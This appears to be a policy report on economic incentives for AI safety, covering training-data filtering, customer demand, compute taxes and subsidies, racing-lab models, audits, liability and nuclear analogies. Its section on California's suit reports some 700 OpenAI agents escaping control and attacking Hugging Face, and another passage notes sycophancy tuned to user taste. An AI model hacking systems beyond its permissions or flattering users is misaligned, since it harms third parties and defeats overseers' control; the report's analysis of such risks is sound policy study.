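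Removing dangerous material from the training data works better, since the model never learns it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a study in which filtering the data made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning certain biological hazards as safeguards added after the first stage of training did. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) also found that further training on harmless text did not restore the dangerous knowledge.

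Filtering is most promising for dangers that depend on specialised knowledge. A model's ability to attack computers would be much harder to remove without also making the model worse at writing and repairing software. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that even where filtering works, users may be able to supply the missing knowledge themselves. It calls attempts to build more lasting safeguards into models promising but not yet robust.

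Some major developers have nevertheless begun to use these methods. OpenAI, for example, retrained its gpt-oss open-weight models on harmful material to see how dangerous they could become, and reported that even then they stayed below its threshold for high capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies a major gap in the evidence on how well such methods work in the real world. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues that restricting open models may undermine safety, accepts that safeguards inside a model are useful only as one layer among several.

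For now, a safe open-weight model gives well-meaning users a free alternative to unsafe models, but it also gives everyone else most of what they need to make an unsafe one.

### What customers pay for

The best evidence that customers will pay for safety concerns risks to the customers themselves. In an experiment in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), people could bid for a label guaranteeing that a personalised AI service would not leak their data. The average bid was close to the financially optimal amount, and people who chose to use the service tended to bid more than that. Real labels rarely offer such a guarantee, so customers would probably pay less for them.

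Businesses also care about how AI providers handle their data. PYMNTS's *The Best Enterprise AI System Is One CFOs Are Allowed to Use* (2026) argues that contract terms on how long a provider keeps a company's data can matter more than the model's benchmark scores. A developer that offers better terms may therefore win customers even if its model is slightly less capable.

Trust may help a company find customers without letting it charge them more. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports a survey in which people who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay for an AI agent. Among those willing to pay, however, trust was not significantly related to the amount. The amounts were mostly small, with a median of $8.99 a month for help at work and $2 for mental health support.

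There is less evidence that people will pay to protect strangers. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a multi-country survey, people rated policies that emphasised safety well above those that emphasised innovation. But they were answering as citizens, and they gave up nothing by supporting a policy. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) tested whether people who say they value safety also give higher ratings to AI answers that are cautious or refuse a request. The relationship was positive but not statistically significant.

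Customers reacted strongly to one dispute over safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic lost a contract with the Pentagon after refusing to loosen its limits on military use of Claude. The next day Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Anthropic said more than a million people a day signed up during the following week, as Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reported.

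OpenAI, which had agreed to replace Anthropic, got the opposite reaction. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's Department of Defense Partnership Backfires* cites figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower showing that US users uninstalled ChatGPT nearly four times as often the day after the announcement. Downloads fell by 13%.

So some consumers will change products over a company's principles, at least when the story is in the news and switching is easy. But downloading an app is a smaller commitment than paying for it every month, and Anthropic also lost work with defence contractors. The dispute concerned mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which are easier to understand than the risk of a future model escaping its developer's control.

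Customers can also reward things that are bad for them. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) suggests that AI companies already adjust their models' sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, to the level users prefer. This limits how far companies will go, since users don't want endless flattery. But companies have little commercial reason to reduce sycophancy below the preferred level, even if less of it would lead to better decisions.

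### The dangers that markets neglect

Nielsen (2024) argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that markets supply safety well when a product harms its users quickly and visibly. His example is the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. Its sales never recovered after several crashes, and other manufacturers learned to build safer aircraft because passengers would not fly in dangerous ones.

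Markets do much worse when the harm is slow, hard to measure or spread over many people. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers replaced it with chemicals called CFCs. CFCs were safer for refrigerator owners but damaged the ozone layer, and it took decades for anyone to understand the problem. No customer had a reason to pay more for a refrigerator without CFCs.

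Nielsen expects AI companies to follow the same pattern. They have good commercial reasons to stop chatbots from insulting customers or giving them obviously dangerous advice, but much less reason to deal with harms that fall on everyone, particularly if doing so would slow their growth. Making a model pleasant and reliable also helps to sell it, and the revenue pays for more powerful models that may be more dangerous. So the safety that customers demand could speed up the development of systems whose main dangers they cannot see.

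Economists' standard remedy is a tax equal to the harm a product does to other people. In the earlier example, where an accident would cost outsiders $50 million, the tax would add $500,000 a year to the price of the unsafe system and $100,000 to that of the safe one. Firms would pay the tax before any accident, so it would influence even those that could not afford the damages.

Setting the rate of a tax on AI risk is difficult. Even for carbon dioxide, which scientists can measure, the US government's estimate of the harm done by each tonne went from about $50 under President Obama to less than $10 under Trump and more than $200 under Biden. Nobody can measure the danger of an AI model in the same way, because an apparently harmless system may have undiscovered abilities. The right tax on a system that could kill everyone would be practically unlimited.

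The tax would also make harmless users pay for damage done by others. Nielsen still thinks the tax is worth trying on narrower problems, such as security flaws and misinformation, where governments could learn how to estimate the harm.

### When 1% do not switch

Even a well-designed tax or a very good product will not persuade everyone. Suppose 1,000 actors could each cause a catastrophe with an unsafe system, and incentives persuade 99% of them to use a safe one. Ten remain. If each of the ten has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them does so is

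1 − 0.98^10 = 18%

Over ten years this rises to 87%. The 2% is an assumption chosen for illustration, and the answer depends heavily on it.

| Actors who do not switch | Chance of catastrophe in a year at 2% each | At 0.1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (nobody switches) | Almost 100% | 63% |
| 100 (90% switch) | 87% | 10% |
| 10 (99% switch) | 18% | 1% |
| 1 (99.9% switch) | 2% | 0.1% |

Persuading 99% of the actors greatly reduces the danger in every case, but if each remaining actor has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, hardly anyone would accept the risk that is left. The remaining actors may also be unusual. Some will have refused the safe system because they want to do harm, which would make them more dangerous than average. Others may be small groups without the skill to cause a catastrophe. If they all depend on the same few models or suppliers, their risks are not independent,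 and the chance that at least one succeeds would be lower than the table suggests.

If cheaper training let 10,000 actors build a dangerous system instead of 1,000, incentives that persuaded 99% of them would still leave 100, and the yearly chance of catastrophe would be 87%. Incentives would have to persuade 99.9% to keep the number at 10. Nielsen fears that science will eventually discover "recipes for ruin", simple and inexpensive instructions that would let an ordinary person or small group do catastrophic damage. If a million people could follow such a recipe, persuading 99.99% of them would still leave 100.

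One reply is that cheap, safe AI also helps everyone else defend themselves. If better defences stopped nine in ten attempts, the yearly risk from each actor would fall from 2% to 0.2%, and the combined risk from ten actors from 18% to 2%. According to IISD's summary, *Expert report identifies AI risks recommends solutions*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends preparing for AI-related harms by strengthening critical infrastructure and institutions' ability to respond to new threats. Widespread access to safe models could make some of this work cheaper, though it would probably help less against biological attacks than against cyberattacks.

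Unsafe developers need customers too. Suppose a company would have to spend $100 million to build an unsafe model, and hopes to recover the money by charging 1,000 customers $100,000 each. If 99% of them choose a safe product instead, the other ten would have to pay $10 million each. Few would, so the company might never build the model. Those ten customers then couldn't buy it, even though no incentive had changed what they wanted.

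Customers' preference for safer systems could strongly influence developers while training is expensive and developers depend on sales. It does nothing to stop a government that pays for its own model, or a group that modifies an open-weight one. Its influence also weakens as training costs fall. If a model cost $100,000 to train, ten customers could fund it with $10,000 each, and a single determined buyer might fund it alone.

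## How subsidies, compute prices, audits and penalties change a race between developers

As long as training a leading model is expensive, only a few developers can do it, and a government can try to influence them directly. It can tax or subsidise compute, pay for safety research, inspect developers' precautions and fine those that fall short. The results depend on how rivals react, since a developer that becomes more careful may fall behind one that doesn't. Economists study these reactions with formal models in which each developer chooses what is best for itself, given what the others do. Most of the numbers in these models are assumptions, so the direction of an effect is more reliable than its size.

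### When dearer compute makes developers safer

Jensen and colleagues model a race for a single prize, such as leadership of the AI market. Each developer decides how much compute to buy and how to divide it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance, so a developer whose system performs twice as well as its only rival's wins two times in three. If any developer causes a disaster, nobody gets the prize and everyone suffers a further loss. A developer's expected payoff is

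u = S × q − (1 − S) × d − r × X

S is the chance that nobody causes a disaster, q is a developer's chance of winning a prize worth 1, and d is what it loses in a disaster. X is the amount of compute it buys, at price r. If a developer moves compute from safety to performance, only that developer benefits from the higher q, but the lower S hurts everyone.

Dearer compute leads developers to buy less of it for both purposes. Buying less for safety makes a disaster more likely, but weaker systems may also be easier to make safe. Among identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that a higher price improves safety only if

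θ > α / β

Here α measures how quickly extra compute improves safety, β measures how quickly it improves performance, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and higher compute prices lead developers to halve the compute they use for safety and for performance. Each developer's odds of avoiding a disaster then rise by 19% if θ is 1.5, but fall by 16% if θ is 0.5.

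Nobody has measured θ for systems that could cause a catastrophe, so a chip tax or a chip shortage could make developers either safer or more reckless. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary of the model, Jensen concludes that changing prices alone does not look like an especially promising way to improve safety.

### Why helping the runner-up can backfire

A government might prefer to lower the price of compute for only some developers. Jensen and colleagues tested this with two developers, one of which got twice as much performance from the same compute. The subsidy halved the price for the developer that received it.

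Helping the weaker developer narrowed the gap between the two and intensified the race. When better performance made safety moderately harder, subsidising the stronger developer worked best, because a bigger lead let it spend more on safety. When it made safety much harder, the safest policy was to subsidise neither developer. Helping the weaker developer could be the better choice only when safety and performance hardly conflicted, because both developers were then willing to invest in safety and a wider gap would have pushed the weaker one to cut corners on it.

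The model also gives little reason to subsidise the developer that cares more about safety. The other developer may take more risks to keep up, and those risks can outweigh the extra care. If the reckless developer gets the subsidy instead, it is under less pressure, and the careful one will not sacrifice much safety to catch up. Subsidising the careful developer was reliably better only when its rival thought safety was almost free and only the winner could cause a disaster.

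In the model, a big enough subsidy to any one developer makes a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because the others can no longer compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. But this assumes the prize has a fixed size. A monopolist that earned more from a more capable system would still have a reason to hurry. The model also leaves out the political power such a company would have.

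Jensen and colleagues reached most of these results by solving the model on a computer for many combinations of parameter values, so they have not proved that the results always hold. Developers in the model choose once, at the same time, and cannot join or leave the race.

### Paying for safety that an auditor can check

Developers can spend a compute subsidy on performance as easily as on safety. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, Jensen's summary of later work with Trager and Emery-Xu, compares more targeted measures. A government could subsidise only safety research. It could also have auditors examine each developer's plans, then either subsidise all spending by developers that will reach a set level of safety or fine developers that won't.

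All of these improved safety more than a general compute subsidy did. The audited subsidy and the fine could also cost significantly less and achieve significantly more safety than paying for safety research. One likely reason is that a developer with cheap safety research can move its own money into performance, whereas an auditor checks the resulting level of safety. The audited subsidy also avoids having to choose a careful developer in advance, since a developer qualifies only if it will still be safe after receiving the money.

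Developers might welcome fines for cutting corners. Suppose two developers would each earn $10 billion if both were careful and $6 billion if both cut corners. If only one cut corners, it would earn $13 billion and the other $4 billion. Each does better by cutting corners whatever the other does, so both end up with $6 billion. If cutting corners always led to a $4 billion fine, each would do better by being careful, and both would earn $10 billion without paying the fine.

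The fine has to be larger if some offenders go uncaught. In this example, it would have to be more than $6 billion if auditors caught only half of them. Auditors would also have to be able to tell whether a system is safe, which is much easier when the danger is a leaking database than when it is a model that might one day escape control.

### Ordinary errors in the supply chain

Most businesses that use AI rent a model from a provider instead of training one. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies who pays for safety in this arrangement. The model has one provider and several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider decides how much safety training data to collect, and then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms add safety data of their own and decide how much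 to sell. Each firm's cost per sale is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

The firm has k examples of its own and the provider has n. The cost of errors before anyone adds safety data is b, β measures how quickly more data reduces them, and a covers all other costs. The provider's data helps every firm at once, but it is less specific to the firm's work, so ρ is less than 1. If ρ is 0.5, for instance, 10,000 of the provider's examples are worth 100 of the firm's.

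Tsoy finds that competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can win customers from its rivals, which raises its own profit much more than the industry's. If ten firms sell fairly similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's similarity scale from 0 to 1) and errors halve whenever safety data doubles, the formulas imply that firms aim for twice as much safety data as would be most profitable for the industry. Tsoy's main measures leave out the harm that accidents do to customers, so this result doesn't mean the public gets too much safety.

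The provider may invest too little. In the basic version of the model, it does not pay for accidents, so it gains from safety only by charging higher fees, and the firms keep part of the benefit. For example, suppose the provider and the firms have equal bargaining power, the firms pay by subscription and add some data of their own, and ρ is 0.5. The provider then collects only a quarter of the data that would maximise industry profit.

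In the model, firms make up for any safety work the provider leaves undone, so their products are just as safe. This costs more overall, because every firm repeats work that the provider could have done once. The provider affects the level of safety only if it invests so much that the firms stop adding anything.

If the firms are still adding data, a government that requires the provider to do somewhat more will save them money without making their products safer. A minimum standard for the finished product works better if it is higher than what firms already achieve. Fines for accidents also increase investment. All of these rules reduce profits, and a very strict one could make firms stop using AI or drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies avoid that problem, but taxpayers must fund them.

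Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and deliberately leaves out catastrophes, which a travel agency has much less commercial reason to prevent.

### Why racing labs go so fast

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) does model catastrophe. It covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each use 5% of their compute for safety research and divide the rest between capability research and serving customers. A lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three labs.

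Going slower reduces the danger because safety researchers have more time to learn before each advance. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, which adds up the risk from each month. A risk of 1% a month for a year comes to 0.12, or about an 11% chance of catastrophe. A racing lab accepts one more month of delay only if

V ≥ N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

V is how much the extra month lowers cumulative hazard, and N is the number of labs. The monthly discount rate r, which is 0.25%, reflects the preference for earlier profits. κ is the effect of a head start on the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so that a lab a year ahead of a rival has 2.5 times the rival's odds of winning, and π at one half. The right-hand side is then about 0.083, or 8.3% a month.

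Most of this comes from the prize. Finishing a month earlier is worth 0.25% to a lab because its profits arrive sooner, and another 2.5% because it is more likely to win. But the lab bears only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, so it will accept a month's delay only if that lowers cumulative hazard by three times the combined 2.75%, or 8.25%. If a common rule set the same pace for everyone, no lab could gain on the others by hurrying, and the pace would reflect all the danger to the labs. A month's delay would then be worthwhile if it lowered cumulative hazard by 0.25%.

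| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

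The common rule would almost stop capability research at first. But Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so after 69 months the labs would have about 2,900 times their initial compute. Even 0.06% of that is more than racing labs would have used for capability research at the start. If only one country adopted the rule, it might lose its lead long before then. In that case, the version with a 12-month limit is more realistic, and it leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

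The 75% figure for racing labs is an input to the model, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also tried 25%, which the common rule reduced to 3.8%. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are only 5–10%, though these are not limited to a full-speed takeoff. If the danger were below about 12%, labs in the model would use more than half their compute for capability research even with no prize for speed.

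Gan also chose κ to make racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, so the model's results cannot confirm that the prize for speed matters as much as it seems to. Removing the prize closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If each lab already counted all the danger from its own research, removing the prize would close only a further 39%.

The benefit of going slower depends mostly on how much safety researchers learn in the extra time. Gan assumes that a year of their work cuts the danger at every later stage by 64%. If they learned nothing, a slower takeoff would only lengthen people's exposure to dangerous systems, so racing labs would not slow down and a common rule would not require them to. For someone who doubts that safety research can progress so steadily, this model is a much weaker reason to support a common rule.

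### What open publication would do

Gan finds that labs would also slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published every capability finding immediately. Each lab's research would then advance every lab's systems equally, so no lab could get ahead by doing more of it. More research would bring the danger forward in the same proportion as the profits, so a lab would have no private advantage to weigh against the danger.

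In practice, a lab usually publishes after a delay, which gives it a head start. At Gan's value of κ, a four-month head start still raises a lab's odds against a rival by about 35%. Labs also keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again. Foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out of the model, can read whatever the labs publish.

In Gan's model, the catastrophe comes from AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The model therefore leaves out criminals who could misuse published methods and hidden projects that could use them to get around a compute cap. Open publication might slow a race between a few large labs while making it easier for others to join.

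### Safer methods and faster labs

People sometimes respond to a safety improvement by taking more risks, as when a driver with better brakes goes faster. Economists call this risk compensation. Labs in Gan's model do the same. When safety research becomes more productive, less danger remains, so labs have less to gain by waiting another month.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if labs kept the same speed | Capability research after labs respond | Risk after labs respond |
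|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 25% higher | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 50% higher | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| Doubled | 32% | 95% | 44% |

The labs cancel between 26% and 34% of the improvement by going faster. Much the same happens if a government makes every lab devote 25% of its compute to safety instead of 5%. Racing labs then use all their remaining compute for capability research, and the risk falls only from 75% to 53.6%. If the labs devoted the same share to safety under a common rule, the risk would be 4.1%.

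Real labs would probably respond less dramatically than those in Gan's model, which lose nothing by leaving their customers without any compute. This is because Gan counts only what labs are worth at the end of the takeoff period, not what they earn during it. But a lab that needs revenue to buy chips could still speed up.

Better safety methods still reduce the risk in all of these cases. They might increase it if labs overestimated them, because a lab that wrongly believed it had halved the danger would speed up without having become any safer. The travel agencies in Tsoy's model instead compensate by adding less safety data of their own when the provider's AI model is safer. As long as they are still adding some, this cancels out the whole improvement.

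### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the one-page pact "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

Each company agreed to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The companies also promised to work to ensure that their systems would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

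The accord therefore includes audits, but not the subsidies for passing or the fines for failing that made audits effective in the work of Jensen, Trager and Emery-Xu. Customers or employees might punish a company for a bad result if they knew about it, but companies don't have to publish their results.

Gan applies the racing model to the accord and concludes that it will not slow the labs down, because each still gains as much as before from going faster. The audits could reduce risk if they led labs to do more safety research or made that research more productive, but labs would offset part of the benefit by speeding up. Even if the accord led every lab to spend five times as much of its compute on safety, which it doesn't require, the risk in the model would remain above 50%.

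The model does not measure how well the audits themselves would work. For example, an outside auditor might notice that a test environment is connected to the internet and prevent a serious accident without affecting the race.

The signatories leave open the possibility of turning their promises into law. Such a law would make the controls compulsory, but Gan points out that each lab could still choose its own speed. The companies might also have trouble agreeing on a speed limit by themselves, since lawyers have warned that even their planned meetings on safety standards could raise antitrust concerns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

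### Anthropic's six-week delay

Two months later Anthropic slowed down on its own. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

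The AI Futures Project expects a much smaller effect on the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Its model gives a median delay of two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic postponed one training run but did not stop its other research.

In Gan's baseline, if all three labs finished three days later, the chance of catastrophe would fall by about 0.2 percentage points. This excludes any benefit from the work Anthropic does during the delay. Better security could matter more than the lost days if it prevented theft of the weights. The delay may also hurt Anthropic less than Amodei suggests. If it finished six weeks behind two otherwise equal rivals, its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33% to 31%, but a three-day delay would make almost no difference.

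Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the takeoff period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei has proposed a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. In the AI Futures Project's model, this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates rest on the generous assumptions that the rule begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

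Even a much larger cut by one lab would reduce the risk less than a common rule could. If one of Gan's three labs cut its capability research from 50% of its compute to 0.06%, the other two would cut theirs only to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%. That drop would be about a quarter of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three labs.

Amodei hopes that a careful company can also influence its rivals through a "Race to the Top," in which companies copy good practices to attract employees and customers (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few people have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

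Gan's model does not include recruitment, so it cannot test this. The evidence is Amodei's experience, and he has an interest in believing that his company makes the others safer. The effect also seems more likely for practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing a safety method, than for giving up months of a lead. Amodei now wants legislation as well as voluntary action. In his earlier essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he acknowledged that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom.

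### Liability and insurance

Liability law gives developers a reason to be careful without requiring a government to decide which safeguards they need. If a developer must pay for the harm it causes, it will buy any safeguard that costs less than the expected damage it prevents. This works for ordinary accidents, as long as victims can show who harmed them.

But a developer, like a firm that buys AI, cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer has $100 billion, and its system has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. A safeguard that halved this chance would save the public an expected $5 billion a year. The developer's own expected loss would fall by $500 million a year, so it would not pay $1 billion a year for the safeguard.

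The largest AI companies have more than $100 billion to lose, which may make their owners more careful. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was reportedly raising money at about $1.4 trillion. But most of this value depends on future profits and could disappear after a disaster, leaving little for the victims to collect.

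Gan's model is an extreme case of this problem because a catastrophe leaves every lab with nothing. A court could not make the guilty lab any worse off, so the threat of a lawsuit would not change any lab's behaviour. A charge that labs paid in advance could change it. If the charge made each lab count all the danger that its research created for the industry, the labs would spend 3.1% of their compute on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 33%. The labs would still race for the prize, and the calculation excludes harm to everyone outside the industry.

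Compulsory insurance is one way to make developers pay in advance for damage they might cause. Suppose the law required the developer with $100 billion to insure itself for $500 billion of damage. An insurer that charged only the expected cost of claims would set the premium at $5 billion a year, or $2.5 billion if the developer installed the safeguard. That saving would give the developer a reason to spend $1 billion on the safeguard. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the developer's work, as an auditor would.

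This depends on whether insurers can estimate the risk. They usually set prices from past claims, and there have been no AI catastrophes. If they charged careful and careless developers the same, insurance would make matters worse, because developers would no longer bear the cost of their accidents. Insurers can also go bankrupt, and might refuse to cover a disaster large enough to ruin them. Insurance is useless against human extinction because nobody would be left to make a claim.

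### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over this and other incidents. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable".

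The suit relies on existing state law. Bonta argues that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices, and that its conduct is a public nuisance because it endangers the public. OpenAI replied that the state appeared to be singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. It also said it had published detailed reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards.

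Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. OpenAI allegedly told investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents. If the court counted each incident as one violation, penalties for 80 incidents would total $400,000, which would hardly influence a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count violations differently, for instance by the number of people a false statement misled, but penalties would reach $1 billion only after 200,000 violations.

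The other remedies could matter more. Bonta wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, which would remove some of the reward for moving fast. He also wants court orders requiring the company to change its practices. The orders would work more like regulation than a price, and they would bind only OpenAI. If they slowed it down, its rivals could take advantage, as with any restraint on a single lab.

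The suit does not depend on a large loss, which is an unusual strength. The attackers reached five customer datasets at Hugging Face, so a claim for compensation alone might be small. The state is instead treating the danger itself as a nuisance, to try to hold a developer responsible for a near miss while the developer can still pay and change its practices.

The suit could also affect what developers disclose. According to the complaint, OpenAI had made only 27 of its incidents public. The state also accuses it of refusing to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knew of (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). A penalty for hiding incidents would encourage developers to report them. But if each reported incident added to the penalty, developers would have a reason not to look for incidents.

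## Evidence from nuclear technology, ozone-depleting chemicals and encryption

AI controls and incentives are too new to show whether either approach can last. Governments have spent much longer trying to limit nuclear weapons, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and strong encryption. The nuclear and ozone treaties combined restrictions with rewards for countries that accepted them. US restrictions on encryption failed, but free and convenient software later made most of the web more secure.

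### Civilian help in return for inspections

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that many more countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) reports that only nine countries have them today, although about 40 could build them. The paper partly credits the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons, though they promised to disarm without setting a date. Every other member gave up the right to build such weapons and had to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear material. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology. Governments pay for the IAEA's inspections mainly through compulsory contributions, and for its technical help mainly through voluntary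 ones.

By the end of 1966, the superpowers had agreed only to ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology. Countries without nuclear weapons objected to giving them up for nothing in return, and the final text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, from June 1968, promises the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information for peaceful uses. The researcher Dane Swango doubts that this was really a trade, because the United States had not committed itself to helping members and also helped some countries outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise was essential for winning over countries without nuclear weapons, whatever American officials intended.

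Some of the civilian help contributed to weapons. In 1974 India tested a bomb containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Most major suppliers then began requiring customers to join non-proliferation agreements. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes a lively debate over whether the system has done more harm than good. Several studies cited by Stafford and Trager find that countries receiving civilian help are more likely to seek weapons, though governments that already want a bomb may also be more eager to get help. One of these studies also finds that joining the NPT makes a country less likely to start a weapons programme.

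Inspectors have also missed secret projects. Iraq, a member of the treaty, hid an enrichment programme until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War gave inspectors wider access. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, concedes that the system has failed to stop several countries, but calls it "one of the last points of stability that we have", as quoted in The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction*.

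### Trading technology for restraint

Stafford and Trager use a mathematical model to examine whether a similar trade could prevent a race between two states to develop AI. One state leads and the other lags. In each period, either can pay for research, which may produce a discovery, an accident that hurts both states, or both. Any discovery might turn out to be "transformative AI", which ends the race, benefits the winner in every later period and costs the loser. Until then, their payoffs in each period are

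Leader: α × (K/2 + G) − c − λ × F

Laggard: α × K/2 − c − λ × F

K is the number of discoveries that both states have, and G is the number that only the leader has. Each discovery is worth α. The research cost c is 1 for a state that does research and 0 for one that doesn't. F is the number of accidents, and λ is the harm each one does to either state.

In the proposed deal, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, they go back to racing. The laggard gets technology without paying for research, and the leader no longer has to worry about losing. Both have fewer accidents, because only one state is testing new technology. But each discovery the leader gives away loses half its value to the leader in every later period.

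In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, an ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 per period, transformative AI gives the winner 1 per period, and losing carries a penalty of 4. The deal works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the leader is one ahead, the laggard has a good enough chance of winning to prefer a race. If the leader is three or more ahead, it is confident enough to stop sharing. If the penalty is 1 instead of 4, the leader refuses to share whatever the size of its lead, because it has less to fear from a race.

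Paying the laggard to stay out can be harder. The gap grows while the laggard does no research, so the leader may eventually have no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the money and race at once. Sharing technology avoids the problem by keeping the laggard close enough to threaten a race.

The deal doesn't always require perfect monitoring. Even if the leader cannot see what the laggard is doing, the laggard may not find secret research worthwhile if it is expensive and an accident could reveal it. If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share them on a fixed schedule, but a run of bad luck might leave it with nothing to share, which could look like cheating.

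The NPT resembles the model in that the superpowers made concessions while several countries were getting close to a bomb. But the NPT involved many countries, and nuclear weapons already existed. The AI deal would also leave the leader free to develop transformative AI, which the model treats as a prize for the winner. Anyone who thinks transformative AI could kill everyone would not want the leader to build it either. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that a total ban may be better for the most dangerous technologies.

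### Replacing bomb-grade fuel

Another way to limit nuclear weapons is to give civilian users a fuel that is much harder to turn into a bomb. Many research reactors from the 1960s and 1970s used highly enriched uranium, which is more than 20% uranium-235. Thieves could make a bomb from the most highly enriched fuel without enriching it further. Since 1978 the United States has led and largely funded a programme to convert these reactors to low-enriched uranium.

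Of 171 reactors designed for highly enriched fuel, 71 had switched to low-enriched fuel, 28 had shut down and 72 still used highly enriched fuel, according to IAEA figures that NucNet reported in 2020. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Final Stretch* (2020) counts 33 countries, plus Taiwan, that had got rid of all their highly enriched uranium. The programme and related efforts had removed nearly seven tons from civilian sites. If all of it had been weapons-grade, it would have been enough for more than 200 bombs, based on the IAEA's benchmark of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 per bomb.

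The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, prefer removing the material to guarding it, because security is "by definition impermanent and potentially imperfect". A government can cut the budget for guards more easily than it can undo a conversion after the old fuel has left the country.

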